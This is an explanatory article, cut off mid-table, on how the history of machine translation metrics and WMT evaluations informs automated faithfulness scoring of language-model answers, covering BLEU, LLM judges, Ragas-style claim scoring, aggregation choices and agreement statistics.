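# What the history of machine translation metrics teaches about automated faithfulness scores

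## Translation metrics and the yearly tests of them

Machine translation systems automatically translate text from one human language into another. Since the early 2000s, their developers have relied heavily on metrics, which are automatic procedures that score the quality of a translation. Faithfulness scores are a newer kind of automatic score, used for language models. When a model answers a question from a set of documents or summarises a report, these scores estimate whether the source text supports everything in the output, a property researchers call faithfulness or groundedness. Another language model now usually produces the score.

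Translation metrics have a long track record, while faithfulness scores are too new to have one. For two decades, researchers have published metric scores alongside human ratings of the same translations and run yearly contests to measure how closely the two agree.

### How people rate translations

In the 1966 ALPAC report, a review of machine translation for American funding agencies, raters scored translations separately for fidelity and intelligibility (Way 2018, *Quality expectations of machine translation*). Fidelity is the extent to which a translation contains the same information as the source, and intelligibility is the extent to which it is well-formed text in the target language. Later work mostly calls these adequacy (or accuracy) and fluency. The two used to go together, so a sentence that read well was usually accurate. Neural systems weakened that link. Way warns that they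 sometimes produce a perfect sentence that does not translate the source at all, and that a careless proofreader may accept it.

Direct assessment (DA), one of three rating methods that matter for the modern record, has a rater give each translation a single number from 0 to 100. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DA raters were mostly non-experts at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which supplies most of the public data.

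Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a human evaluation method, despite its name. Professional translators mark every stretch of text that contains an error and give each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The score is the sum of the penalties, where a minor error usually adds 1 point and a major error 5. A translation with two minor errors and one major error has a penalty of 7, which some publications write as −7.

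Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise. Raters still mark errors as minor or major but skip the categories, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the guidance for the 2025 ratings, which labelled 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect".

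Human evaluation takes time. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) timed professional translators as they rated Japanese translations of English texts from ten systems and translators. Rating a segment (here roughly a paragraph) took 77.8 seconds on average when translations were shown one at a time, and 53.7 seconds when three were shown side by side. Even at the faster pace, rating ten versions of the 97 test segments once takes more than fourteen hours of skilled work for one language pair, and two raters of the same translation still differed by 17 points on average. Way calls human evaluation "slow, expensive and inconsistent". Juraska and colleagues add that new models now appear monthly, so it is infeasible to run a human study for each.

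### BLEU

Developers who change a translation system want to know the same day whether the change helped. BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) met that need in 2002 and remained the usual metric long after better ones existed. It counts the words and phrases that a system's output shares with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text.

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes a precision pₙ, which is the number of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference, divided by the total number of n-grams in the output. BLEU clips the matches, so each n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision against any reference that contains "the".

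Precision alone would reward a system for producing only the few words it was sure of, so the formula includes a brevity penalty BP. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Suppose the reference reads "The committee postponed the vote until Monday morning", eight words, and two systems produce the following:

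- System A: "The committee put off the vote until Monday morning"
- System B: "The committee postponed the vote until Tuesday"

Seven of the nine words in System A's output match the reference, and its four precisions are 7/9, 5/8, 3/7 and 2/6. Their geometric mean is 0.51, with no brevity penalty. System B's precisions are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, with a geometric mean of 0.81. Its output is one word shorter than the reference, so the penalty is e^(1 − 8/7), or 0.87, and the score is 0.70. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the correct paraphrase gets 51 and the translation with the wrong day gets 70.

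The example is a little unfair to BLEU, because its designers meant it for whole documents. It pools the counts over all the sentences of a test before dividing, so the effect of chance word choices partly averages out. Way notes that developers often used it on single sentences anyway. But even over many sentences, BLEU doesn't compare the translation with the source, which is why the translation with the wrong day scores well. It measures resemblance to one acceptable translation, and a sentence usually has many.

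Other metrics also need a reference translation but give credit for near matches. chrF counts matching runs of characters instead of words, so a word with the same stem but a different ending gets partial credit. YiSi-1 compares numerical representations of words from a pretrained language model, so "postponed" and "delayed" count as close.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

Once enough human ratings had accumulated, researchers could train a network to predict them. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in many languages, to turn the source, the output and the reference each into a vector. It then computes the products and absolute differences between the output's vector and each of the other two, and a small network turns these into a score. Training brings the scores as close as possible to the human ratings. A second version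 learns from pairs of translations to place the one people rated higher closer to the source and the reference.

COMET was substantially better than BLEU. On English-to-German pairs from 2019 in which people had rated one translation clearly above the other, BLEU scored the better translation higher about 62% of the time, and the best COMET model did so about 71% of the time. (These shares follow from the rank correlations that Rei and colleagues report, 0.248 and 0.427.) Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time, so even the best COMET model was still far from reliable.

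Rei and colleagues tried giving the final network the source vector directly, in addition to the comparisons. This helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and by a negligible 0.0009 in those. They suspected that the most important information came from the reference, though the comparisons between output and source brought some benefit.

Quality estimation means scoring a translation against its source, without a reference. It used to be a separate research field with its own contests. CometKiwi, a 2022 quality estimation metric related to COMET, is trained in much the same way, but its network receives only the source and the output.

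Google's MetricX-25 is a single model that can score translations with or without a reference. Juraska and colleagues started with Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and gave it an output layer that returns a score instead of text. They trained it first on DA ratings from 2015 to 2023 and then on a mixture of DA and MQM ratings, using some examples with references and some without. They also added a small number of artificial bad translations, because certain failures are too rare in the real data for a model to learn from. These included translations that omit or add material and fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

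### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another system's output. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), Kocmi and Federmann prompted GPT models to score translations, without training them on human ratings, and beat the established metrics on a WMT test set. Their follow-up, *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), had GPT-4 work more like an MQM rater. The prompt contained a source segment, its translation, a list of error categories and three worked examples, which were the same for every language pair. GPT-4 listed the errors and labelled each one critical, major or minor, with weights of 25, 5 and 1. On that year's blind test, the method ranked 96.5% of system pairs in the same order as the human raters without using a reference translation, compared with 85.9% for BLEU, which did use one.

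Such a judge lists specific errors, so a person can check them. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) extends the GEMBA prompt so that the model also explains each error. In one example in the prompt, the error is a German translation's omission of the phrase "the account holder". The lists can be wrong in systematic ways. An early version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt included a category for local conventions such as date and currency formats. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, 32% of reported errors fell into that category, including the word "Euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about a ticket price. Kocmi and Federmann deleted the category from the prompt. About half of those errors then reappeared in other categories and the other half disappeared, though the translations had not changed.

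They also advised caution about the method in general, because the company behind a proprietary model can change it at any time and outsiders cannot tell whether published test data were in its training set.

LLM judges have improved since. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, then compared judges with them on F1, which combines the share of true errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. One expert checked against the others scored 45.5. The GEMBA-MQM prompt, run on the much newer GPT-5.4, scored 31.3, and a design that merges the error lists of three different models scored 52.1, at about a twentieth of the cost of the experts. So the best judges now find errors about as well as a professional does. The experts' own score is low, however, which suggests that it is hard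 to agree on what counts as an error. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference, with F1 ranging from 27.0 to 39.3 for the same underlying model.

### What happens at WMT each year

WMT runs several contests, which it calls shared tasks, and two of them concern metrics. The general translation task tests translation systems. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced the 2026 round as the 21st. The organisers release documents new to the participants, give teams two weeks to submit translations, and add output from online services and popular language models. Human raters then score the results. The 2025 round included 60 systems, 24 of which the organisers had collected.

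The human ranking is the official one. In 2025 the organisers circulated an automatic ranking before it, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that use a metric to choose among their own candidate outputs. For 2026, WMT (2026) dropped the preliminary ranking and planned human ratings for nearly every system.

The evaluation task reuses this material to test the metrics. Participants receive the sources, the translations and any references, and return scores. The organisers then compare these scores with the human ratings, which is called meta-evaluation. Until 2024 there were separate tasks for metrics that use a reference and for quality estimation. In 2025 the organisers merged them and compared 48 scoring systems on 16 language pairs. They included two "sentinel" metrics, one of which is given only the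 source and the other only the translation. Neither can measure whether a translation is accurate, so if one still agrees well with the human ratings, the test is rewarding something other than accuracy.

The 2026 round covers 21 language pairs and uses contrastive ESA, the side-by-side method of Zouhar and colleagues, as the human standard. In a new contest, participants must say whether each segment is free of errors, in order to find segments that can go out without further human work (WMT, 2026). Such a yes-or-no label always depends on a chosen threshold, which the label itself does not show. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, entered an LLM judge based on GPT-5.4 that returns only a score. They developed it on older ESA data with a definition of "error-free" similar to the contest's, which required a human score of at least 85 and no marked error.

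### System level and segment level

A metric can be used to compare translations at two levels. At the system level, its scores are averaged over a whole test set to judge which of two systems is better. At the segment level, its scores are used to judge which of two translations of the same passage is better. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the other. If a metric's mistakes on single segments are random, they largely cancel in an average over several hundred, so the metric can be poor on any given segment and still rank systems well, but mistakes that all lean the same way remain in the average.

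The 2025 results show how much the two can differ. The figures below, from Lavie and colleagues, are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. Each is a form of pairwise accuracy, roughly the share of comparisons in which the metric agrees with the human rater, with a maximum of 1. The two columns use different formulas, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Metric | What it compares the translation with | System level | Segment level |
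|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA-v2, an updated GEMBA | source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | source, and reference if there is one | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
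| CometKiwi | source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

GPT-4.1 was the best of all 48 at ranking systems, but it did worse than BLEU on single segments. The results surprised the organisers, because trained metrics had won in earlier years. They point out that the 2025 texts were harder and longer than before and the languages more varied. The trained metrics also did worse because some teams had tuned their translation systems to them. One year's results are not enough to conclude that BLEU is the better metric.

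In the bottom two rows, CometKiwi, whose only task is to check a translation against its source, did slightly worse than a metric that doesn't use the source at all. The same happened on the two language pairs without references. This may be partly because the 2025 test used long passages and rarer languages, on which an older model trained on earlier data was bound to do poorly. But the result shows that a metric can take in both the source and the translation, and have some agreement with human raters, without much evidence that it is comparing the two.

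The system-level column is relevant to someone choosing between two products, but the segment-level column matters more for a filter that has to stop individual bad outputs before users see them.

### Quality estimation and faithfulness judging

Quality estimation scores a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. A faithfulness judge does the same for an answer or a summary, using a document or a set of search results as the source. People build both kinds of scorer by training a model on human labels or by prompting a large language model. The two can therefore fail in many of the same ways. For example, the output may contain a fluent sentence with no basis in the source, and either scorer may rate it highly because it is fluent.

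The most important limit of the parallel concerns omission. A translation must convey the whole source, so the GEMBA-MQM prompt lists both addition and omission as errors of accuracy, and the scale of Zouhar and colleagues reserves its top band for "complete meaning transfer". A grounded answer need not cover its whole source. If someone asks for the date of a contract, a good answer uses only one line of a forty-page document. Additions and distortions therefore count as errors of faithfulness too, but omissions mostly do not. An answer that leaves out a crucial qualification is a hard case, because what remains may mislead. A quality estimation model applied unchanged to summaries would penalize them for omissions that any summary has to make.

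A translation must be complete, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty to stop systems from scoring well with output that is too short. Faithfulness alone has no equivalent safeguard. An answer with almost no content can be perfectly faithful, so a faithfulness score needs a separate measure of usefulness.

Judging faithfulness also requires a different search from judging translation. A translated sentence normally has a counterpart in a known place in the source. The support for a claim in an answer may be anywhere in a long document, or may require combining two distant passages, and a judge that fails to find it will mark a true statement as unsupported. But faithfulness is the narrower property. Translation scores mix accuracy with fluency and style, whereas a clumsy sentence is still faithful if the source fully supports it.

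## How a faithfulness score is computed

The usual faithfulness score is a fraction. *Ragas* (2023) proposed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model then writes an answer from the passages that the search returns. If S is the set of statements in the answer, and V is the set of those that the passages support, the score is

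F = |V| / |S|

Ragas is now a software package, and Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a page of its documentation, has a small example. The source passage describes Albert Einstein as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879. A model answers that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. A language model splits the answer into two statements, one about the country and one about the date, and compares each with the passage. The country passes and the date fails, so the score is 0.5. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula. (Researchers also call a model's reasoning "faithful" when its stated reasons match its actual ones, which is a different property and not the one meant here.)

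The software has to split the output into claims, find the evidence for each claim, reach a verdict on it and combine the verdicts into a number. Longer answers and sources make each step harder. Errors can also occur between the last two steps. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that a language model returns its verdicts as text, so a parser must extract the labels before the software can count them.

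### Splitting the output into claims

A language model normally splits the answer into a list of short sentences, each of which a checker should be able to verify alone. The later steps use this list instead of the answer, so they cannot recover anything the model distorted or dropped.

Claims often lose their context when a splitter extracts them. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, discuss a sentence that calls someone named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If a splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a checker may find a passage about a Miller who designs buildings and mark the claim as supported. *MedScore* (2025) describes a similar fault in medical answers, where a splitter may drop a condition. For example, if the source and the answer both call a drug safe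 for adults without kidney disease, but the splitter extracts "The drug is safe for adults", the source does not support that claim and a faithful answer gets a lower score.

It isn't obvious how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson consider people's judgments too subjective to rely on, so they propose a test. A language model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and the system searches for evidence for both versions. The missing context matters if the verdict changes or if the evidence for the original claim doesn't support the rewritten one. About a fifth of the claims from each of four splitting methods had one of these problems. The test used web searches, which can return passages about different people with the same name, so the problem is probably smaller when the source is a single document.

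The same four methods also differed in what they kept. Metropolitansky and Larson ran them on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The answers supported 99% of the claims that a method called VeriScore extracted, but those claims covered only 56% of the checkable information. An error in the other 44% could not have affected a score. A method called DnD covered 92%, but the answers did not support 11% of its claims, so a checker would have graded the model on statements that differed from what it wrote. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, did well on both measures, with 99% of its claims supported and 88% of the information covered, although it discards any sentence whose ambiguity it cannot resolve.

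A splitter can also correct errors in the answer it is splitting. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, split biographies of famous people in which one year was deliberately wrong. When the model was told to fix incorrect facts, 4.3% of its claims contradicted the biography, typically because it had restored the true year. With neutral instructions, 0.2% did, and most of those turned out on inspection to be labelling mistakes. So the fault is rare, at least in this model, unless the model is told to make corrections. Yen did not measure the effect on scores, but a silently corrected claim could pass a check that the original sentence would fail.

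Even when the splitter makes no errors, the score depends on what counts as one claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a two-sentence text. The first sentence places France in Europe, and the second gives its population as of 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims. RefChecker, which breaks text into triples of subject, relation and object, extracts four, because the year and the exclusion become separate claims. If only the year is wrong, the text scores 1/2 under VeriScore and 3/4 under RefChecker. An unsupported detail that appears in three claims counts three times.

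Liu and colleagues keep each main fact together with its qualifiers for the search, count the fact and its qualifiers separately for the score, and remove duplicates. This is sensible, but any such rule is a convention. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California can be split until it yields the claim "California exists". On their Copilot answers, the number of claims ranged from about 7,400 with VeriScore to about 27,700 with DnD. Scores of 0.9 from two different splitters are therefore not comparable.

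### Finding the evidence

The next step is to find the part of the source that is relevant to each claim. If the source is short, the judge's prompt can include all of it. Longer sources require workarounds, and each of the several in use can miss relevant passages in a different way.

Some checkers compare the claim with one piece of the source at a time. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) describes two of them. SummaC pairs single sentences of the summary with single sentences of the document, and AlignScore works with larger chunks. Suppose a contract gives its signing date, 3 March 2024, on page 1 and its term, two years from signing, on page 30. An answer that the contract expires in March 2026 is right, but neither passage supports it alone.

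Other systems search the source first. Liu and colleagues cut Wikipedia articles into chunks and had a ranking model pick the ten most relevant to each claim. A true claim looks unsupported if the chunk that supports it ranks below the top ten.

The software package DeepEval condenses the source instead. According to its *Faithfulness* documentation, users can limit how many facts the judge extracts from the source, and the judge then keeps those it rates most important. This can lead to the opposite mistake, where an answer contradicts a minor detail of the source but still passes because the judge left that detail out.

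Length limits used to force such workarounds. The first version of HHEM, a checker from the company Vectara, could process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The second version removed that limit, according to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*. Current tests use documents of up to 32,000 tokens. On its public leaderboard, Vectara found that the measured rate of hallucination, or unsupported content, generally rises with the length of the article. This could be because models make more mistakes on long articles or because the checker misses more of the evidence in them, and the published rates cannot separate the two explanations.

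### Reaching a verdict

The checker receives a claim with its evidence and returns a label or a probability. Early checkers borrowed their method from natural language inference (NLI), a research task in which a classifier decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A claim is faithful only if the source entails it, so a claim about something the source doesn't mention is unfaithful even if it's true.

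General NLI classifiers are not very good at this. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled by hand whether the answer entailed each of 80 extracted claims. An NLI model's labels differed from theirs on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while those of a prompted GPT-4o differed on five. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that specialised classifiers either accept only short texts or cannot do the reasoning the task requires.

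Developers have since trained small models for this job. HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) takes a source and a text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters. Vectara trained it partly on RAGTruth, a set of model outputs in which people had marked the hallucinations, and keeps the other details confidential. MiniCheck, which has versions with 355 million and 7 billion parameters, makes up for the shortage of human labels with examples of hallucination that GPT-4 wrote. (The artificial bad translations in MetricX-25's training data served a similar purpose.) Such models need little compute, and Ragas offers HHEM-2.1-Open as a replacement for the language model at the verdict step. Vectara also argues for them on the grounds that a language model judging the output of a similar model may create an "echo chamber".

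Most packages still use a large language model as the judge, so the rule for passing a claim is whatever the prompt makes it. Ragas passes a claim if one can infer it from the source. DeepEval passes a claim if it doesn't contradict the source, and by default it also passes claims that are ambiguous. The two rules sound alike, but they come apart on every claim that the source doesn't mention. (DeepEval's own list of frequently asked questions seems to follow the stricter rule, since it explains that a true claim absent from the source counts as unfaithful.)

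In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions from retrieved passages and scored the answers with DeepEval. Average faithfulness was between 0.89 and 0.90 across five search methods. When they removed the passages, it rose to 0.98 because, as they explain, the answers no longer had a source to contradict. A rule that requires support would have failed every factual claim in those answers. The system without passages had the highest faithfulness score in the study but was by far the least useful, as the score for whether an answer addressed the question fell from about 0.7 to 0.29.

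Small differences in prompt wording can also matter. In *GroUSE*, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2025) ran Ragas and DeepEval on 144 test cases, with GPT-4 as the judge for both. The faithfulness results differed significantly, and Muller and colleagues attributed this to the prompts.

The score also depends on how much inference the judge allows. A judge has to make a small inference to pass "Einstein was born in Germany" based on "German-born", and it has to do some arithmetic to pass the expiry date of the contract. A judge that requires claims to be stated outright will wrongly flag both as invented. Knowledge from outside the source is harder still to handle. If an article mentions Paris and the summary calls it the French capital, the summary has added something that the article doesn't contain, though few readers would object. The annotators of FaithBench, a set of human-labelled summaries,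 labelled such additions "Benign" and cases they could not settle "Questionable". A judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts has to either pass or flag these cases. When Tamber and colleagues tested their own judge on 84 summaries labelled "Benign", it passed 50 and flagged 34.

### One verdict for the whole output

A judge can also skip the splitting and assess the whole output at once. This keeps every claim in context, but the judge has to notice one wrong detail in a long text. Tamber and colleagues ran several checkers both ways on four sets of human-labelled summaries, and neither way was consistently better.

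Vectara's leaderboard applies HHEM to whole summaries. Each language model summarises more than 7,700 articles, and any summary that HHEM scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The leaderboard reports the percentage of hallucinated summaries for each model. Vectara uses a commercial version of HHEM, which DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page identifies as HHEM-2.3. Outsiders with the open version therefore cannot reproduce the figures exactly.

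FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, uses large language models as judges. Each of its 1,719 tasks consists of a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. A judge marks a response inaccurate if any claim in it needs support from the document and lacks it. Jacovi and colleagues compared seven prompt templates for the judges. With one template, GPT-4o accepted 94% of the responses that people had found ungrounded, and with another, which required structured output, it accepted 32%.

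The benchmark averages the scores of several judges because language models tend to favour their own outputs. The original version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. If one judge accepts 80% of a model's responses and the other accepts 60%, the score is 70%. Averaging reduces the effect of a preference that only one judge has, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both judges make.

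FaithJudge, the method of Tamber and colleagues, gives the judge human-labelled examples. It builds on FaithBench, which contains 75 articles, each summarised by ten language models. People marked the hallucinated passages and labelled how serious they were. When a new model summarises one of the articles, the judge's prompt includes the earlier summaries of that article and their annotations. This probably helps because models tend to make errors in the same places in a text. As the number of examples in the prompt grew, the judge caught more of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged only slightly more of the faithful summaries. However, FaithJudge works only on sources that people have already annotated, so it can rank models on a fixed set of articles but can't check an answer about a new document.

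### Combining the verdicts

Suppose that a system gives 100 answers of 10 claims each. Seventy answers have full support in the source, and thirty contain one unsupported claim. Each of the thirty scores 0.9 on the Ragas formula, so the average is

(70 × 1 + 30 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.97

A system can score 0.97 even when 30% of its answers contain an error, though a reader could easily take the score to mean that only 3% do. A second system that produces 97 perfect answers and three in which every claim is invented also scores 0.97. The all-or-nothing rule of FACTS Grounding would separate them, giving the first system 70% and the second 97%, but it treats an answer with one unsupported claim the same as an answer with ten. Both scores are correct, but the average describes claims, while the all-or-nothing score describes answers, which are what users receive.

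The gap between the two widens with length. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims per answer. With p = 0.03 this comes to 26% for answers of 10 claims and 60% for answers of 30, although the average score is 0.97 in both cases. Real errors probably cluster, which would make the shares smaller. The same arithmetic applies to the checker's own mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, again independently, an all-or-nothing rule will fail 18% of perfectly faithful 10-claim answers. Long answers therefore look worse under this rule even when nothing is wrong with them.

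The average also depends on whether it is taken over answers or over claims. If one answer has two claims, one of them unsupported, and another has eighteen claims, all supported, the mean of the two scores is 0.75, but 95% of the claims are supported. DeepEval's strict mode gives an answer 1 if it is perfect and 0 otherwise. Without strict mode, the default pass mark is 0.5, so an answer with four unsupported claims out of ten passes.

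Finally, a scoring method must specify how to count refusals, because an answer with no claims would make the denominator zero. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and separately reports the share of articles that the model summarised. FACTS Grounding has its judges decide whether a response addresses the request at all, and counts it as inaccurate if it doesn't. If a model declines 20 of 100 tasks and makes unsupported claims in 8 of the other 80, Vectara's method gives it a hallucination rate of 10% and an answer rate of 80%, while the FACTS Grounding method gives it an accuracy of 72%.

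### What the score leaves out

A faithfulness score does not test whether the source is correct. If a retrieved page contains an outdated dose, an answer that repeats the dose counts as faithful, and one that corrects it from the model's own knowledge does not. This is deliberate. Muller and colleagues, for instance, require a model to follow the documents even where they contradict what it learned in training, so that users can trace each statement to a source. A high score is therefore evidence that the documents support the answer, but someone has to check separately that the documents are accurate.

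The score is also a poor measure of omissions. Muller and colleagues list seven ways an answer based on documents can fail, including leaving out relevant information, adding irrelevant information and wrongly claiming that the documents contain no answer. The Ragas formula captures only one of these failures, distorted or unsupported claims.

The eligibility check in FACTS Grounding serves roughly the same purpose as BLEU's brevity penalty. It is meant to catch responses such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", when that is the whole answer and the user had asked for the reasons. The check is coarse, so an answer that covers most of the request but omits one important warning may well pass. Some methods, such as SAFE, measure coverage directly by setting a target number of facts for an answer. Liu and colleagues decided against this because the choice of target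 is subjective. A model could also avoid hallucination by copying out the article, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. Vectara's instructions discourage this by limiting summaries to 20% of the article's length.

The Ragas formula also gives every claim the same weight, regardless of how much harm an error could do. In a ten-claim summary of a patient's treatment, naming the wrong clinic lowers the score by 0.1, and so does giving a dose that is ten times too high. Translation researchers have at least a partial solution in MQM's severity weights.

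## How agreement with human judgment is measured

To test a metric, researchers compare its scores with human ratings of the same outputs and report how closely the two agree. The resulting figure depends on the metric, but just as much on who gave the ratings, which outputs they rated and which statistic the researchers used. Readers often overlook this and treat the figure as a property of the metric.

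### The human ratings

For years WMT relied on researchers and crowd workers for its ratings, because professional translators cost more. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, checked these ratings against professional ones. Professionals used MQM to mark the errors in ten sets of English to German translations and ten sets of Chinese to English translations from the 2020 contest. Two or three of the ten sets for each language pair were human translations. WMT's own ratings for Chinese to English came from crowd workers, who saw a reference translation instead of the source. Those for English to German came from a mix of researchers and translators.

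The professionals ranked the translations very differently. One of the German translations was a deliberately free paraphrase of a human reference. WMT's raters had put it last of ten, but the professionals put it third, behind the other two human translations and ahead of every machine translation. In Chinese to English, one human translation rose from last of nine to second of ten, while a system from the company DiDi fell from second to ninth. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

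Almost all of the metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's own human ratings did. So a metric can look poor because the human ratings used to judge it are poor. But when Freitag and colleagues added the human translations to the systems to be ranked, the metrics' average agreement with the professionals dropped sharply, because the professionals rated the human translations far above the machine ones and the metrics did not.

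Professionals also disagree with each other. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2025 contest, all the raters for a language pair scored the same small set of translations. The correlation between two raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was lowest for English to Maasai, at 0.17, and highest for English to Egyptian Arabic, at 0.96. It was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, where the raters were professional translators or linguists with experience of the task. The Arabic figure is probably so high because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, a failure that raters could easily agree on.

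*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports such disagreement on a scale of 0 to 100. Ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for one translation averaged 15.6 points. Tencent's LLM judge, TransRubric, varied by only 3.3 points when the team ran it ten times. The team takes this as evidence that the judge is more consistent than people. However, ten runs of one judge will repeat any bias it has, so the small variation is no evidence that the scores are right.

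Disagreement among raters limits how closely any metric can correlate with their scores. Suppose that each rater's score is the true quality plus a random error, that the errors of two raters are independent and equally large, and that their scores correlate at ρ. A metric that measured true quality perfectly would then correlate with either rater at √ρ. For Maasai, where ρ is 0.17, this limit is 0.41, and for Egyptian Arabic it is 0.98. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be close to the limit for Maasai but far below it for Egyptian Arabic.

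A ranking of systems can be reliable even when single ratings are not, because random errors largely cancel in an average, but this requires many ratings. Freitag and colleagues resampled their own data and estimated that a ranking close to the one from all their ratings (a Kendall correlation of 0.9, a statistic explained below) needs 951 MQM ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Averaging does not remove a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for literal translations.

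### Disagreement about faithfulness

People who label faithfulness disagree too, partly because the rule is unclear about cases such as the harmless additions that FaithBench's annotators labelled "Benign". Tamber and colleagues' judge was right on 60% of the summaries with such additions if the additions count as faithful, and on 40% if they don't.

Plain mistakes in the labels lower the ceiling further. If an annotator mislabels 10% of outputs, a perfect judge will agree with the labels only 90% of the time. A second annotator who also mislabels 10%, independently of the first, will agree with the first 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge can get above 90% only by repeating some of the first annotator's mistakes, so near the ceiling a higher agreement figure may mean a worse judge. This can happen if the judge's developers trained it on labels from the same people.

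### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Suppose that human raters and a metric have each scored four translation systems:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 51 |
| B | 82 | 50 |
| C | 84 | 53 |
| D | 86 | 52 |

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points come to a straight line. With x for the human scores, y for the metric scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their means:

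r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. In this example, it is 6/√(20 × 5), or 0.60.

Kendall's correlation, τ, uses only the order of the scores. The four systems form six pairs. The metric puts four in the same order as the raters and reverses two (A with B, and C with D), so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the raters' order, is 4/6 = 0.67. If there are no ties, accuracy is (τ + 1)/2, so the two contain the same information. Guessing gives a τ of about 0 and an accuracy of about 0.5.

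Pearson's r depends on the size of the differences, so one extreme system can dominate it. Statistics that use only rank order avoid this, but they count a swap of two nearly equal systems as heavily as a swap of the best and the worst.

### Two bad systems

Suppose the comparison also includes a fifth system, E, which is terrible. The raters give it 40 and the metric gives it 30. Including E raises Pearson's r from 0.60 to 0.99, although the metric still gets the same two pairs wrong. Pairwise accuracy rises less, from 0.67 to 0.80.

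Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this effect in WMT's results for 2019. They needed a rule for deciding which systems were outliers. The obvious method, counting standard deviations from the mean, works badly because an extreme system shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. They used medians instead. For the human scores s:

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

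z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

Mathur and colleagues removed every system whose z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the median human score is 82 and the median distance from it is 2, so MAD is 2.97 and E has a z of −14. The ordinary method would have kept E, which is only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. They applied the rule to the human scores alone. If a system's metric score is an outlier but its human score isn't, the metric may be wrong, and the test should count that error against the metric.

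For English to German, the rule removed two of 22 systems. Pearson's r changed as follows:

| Metric | What it compares the translation with | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
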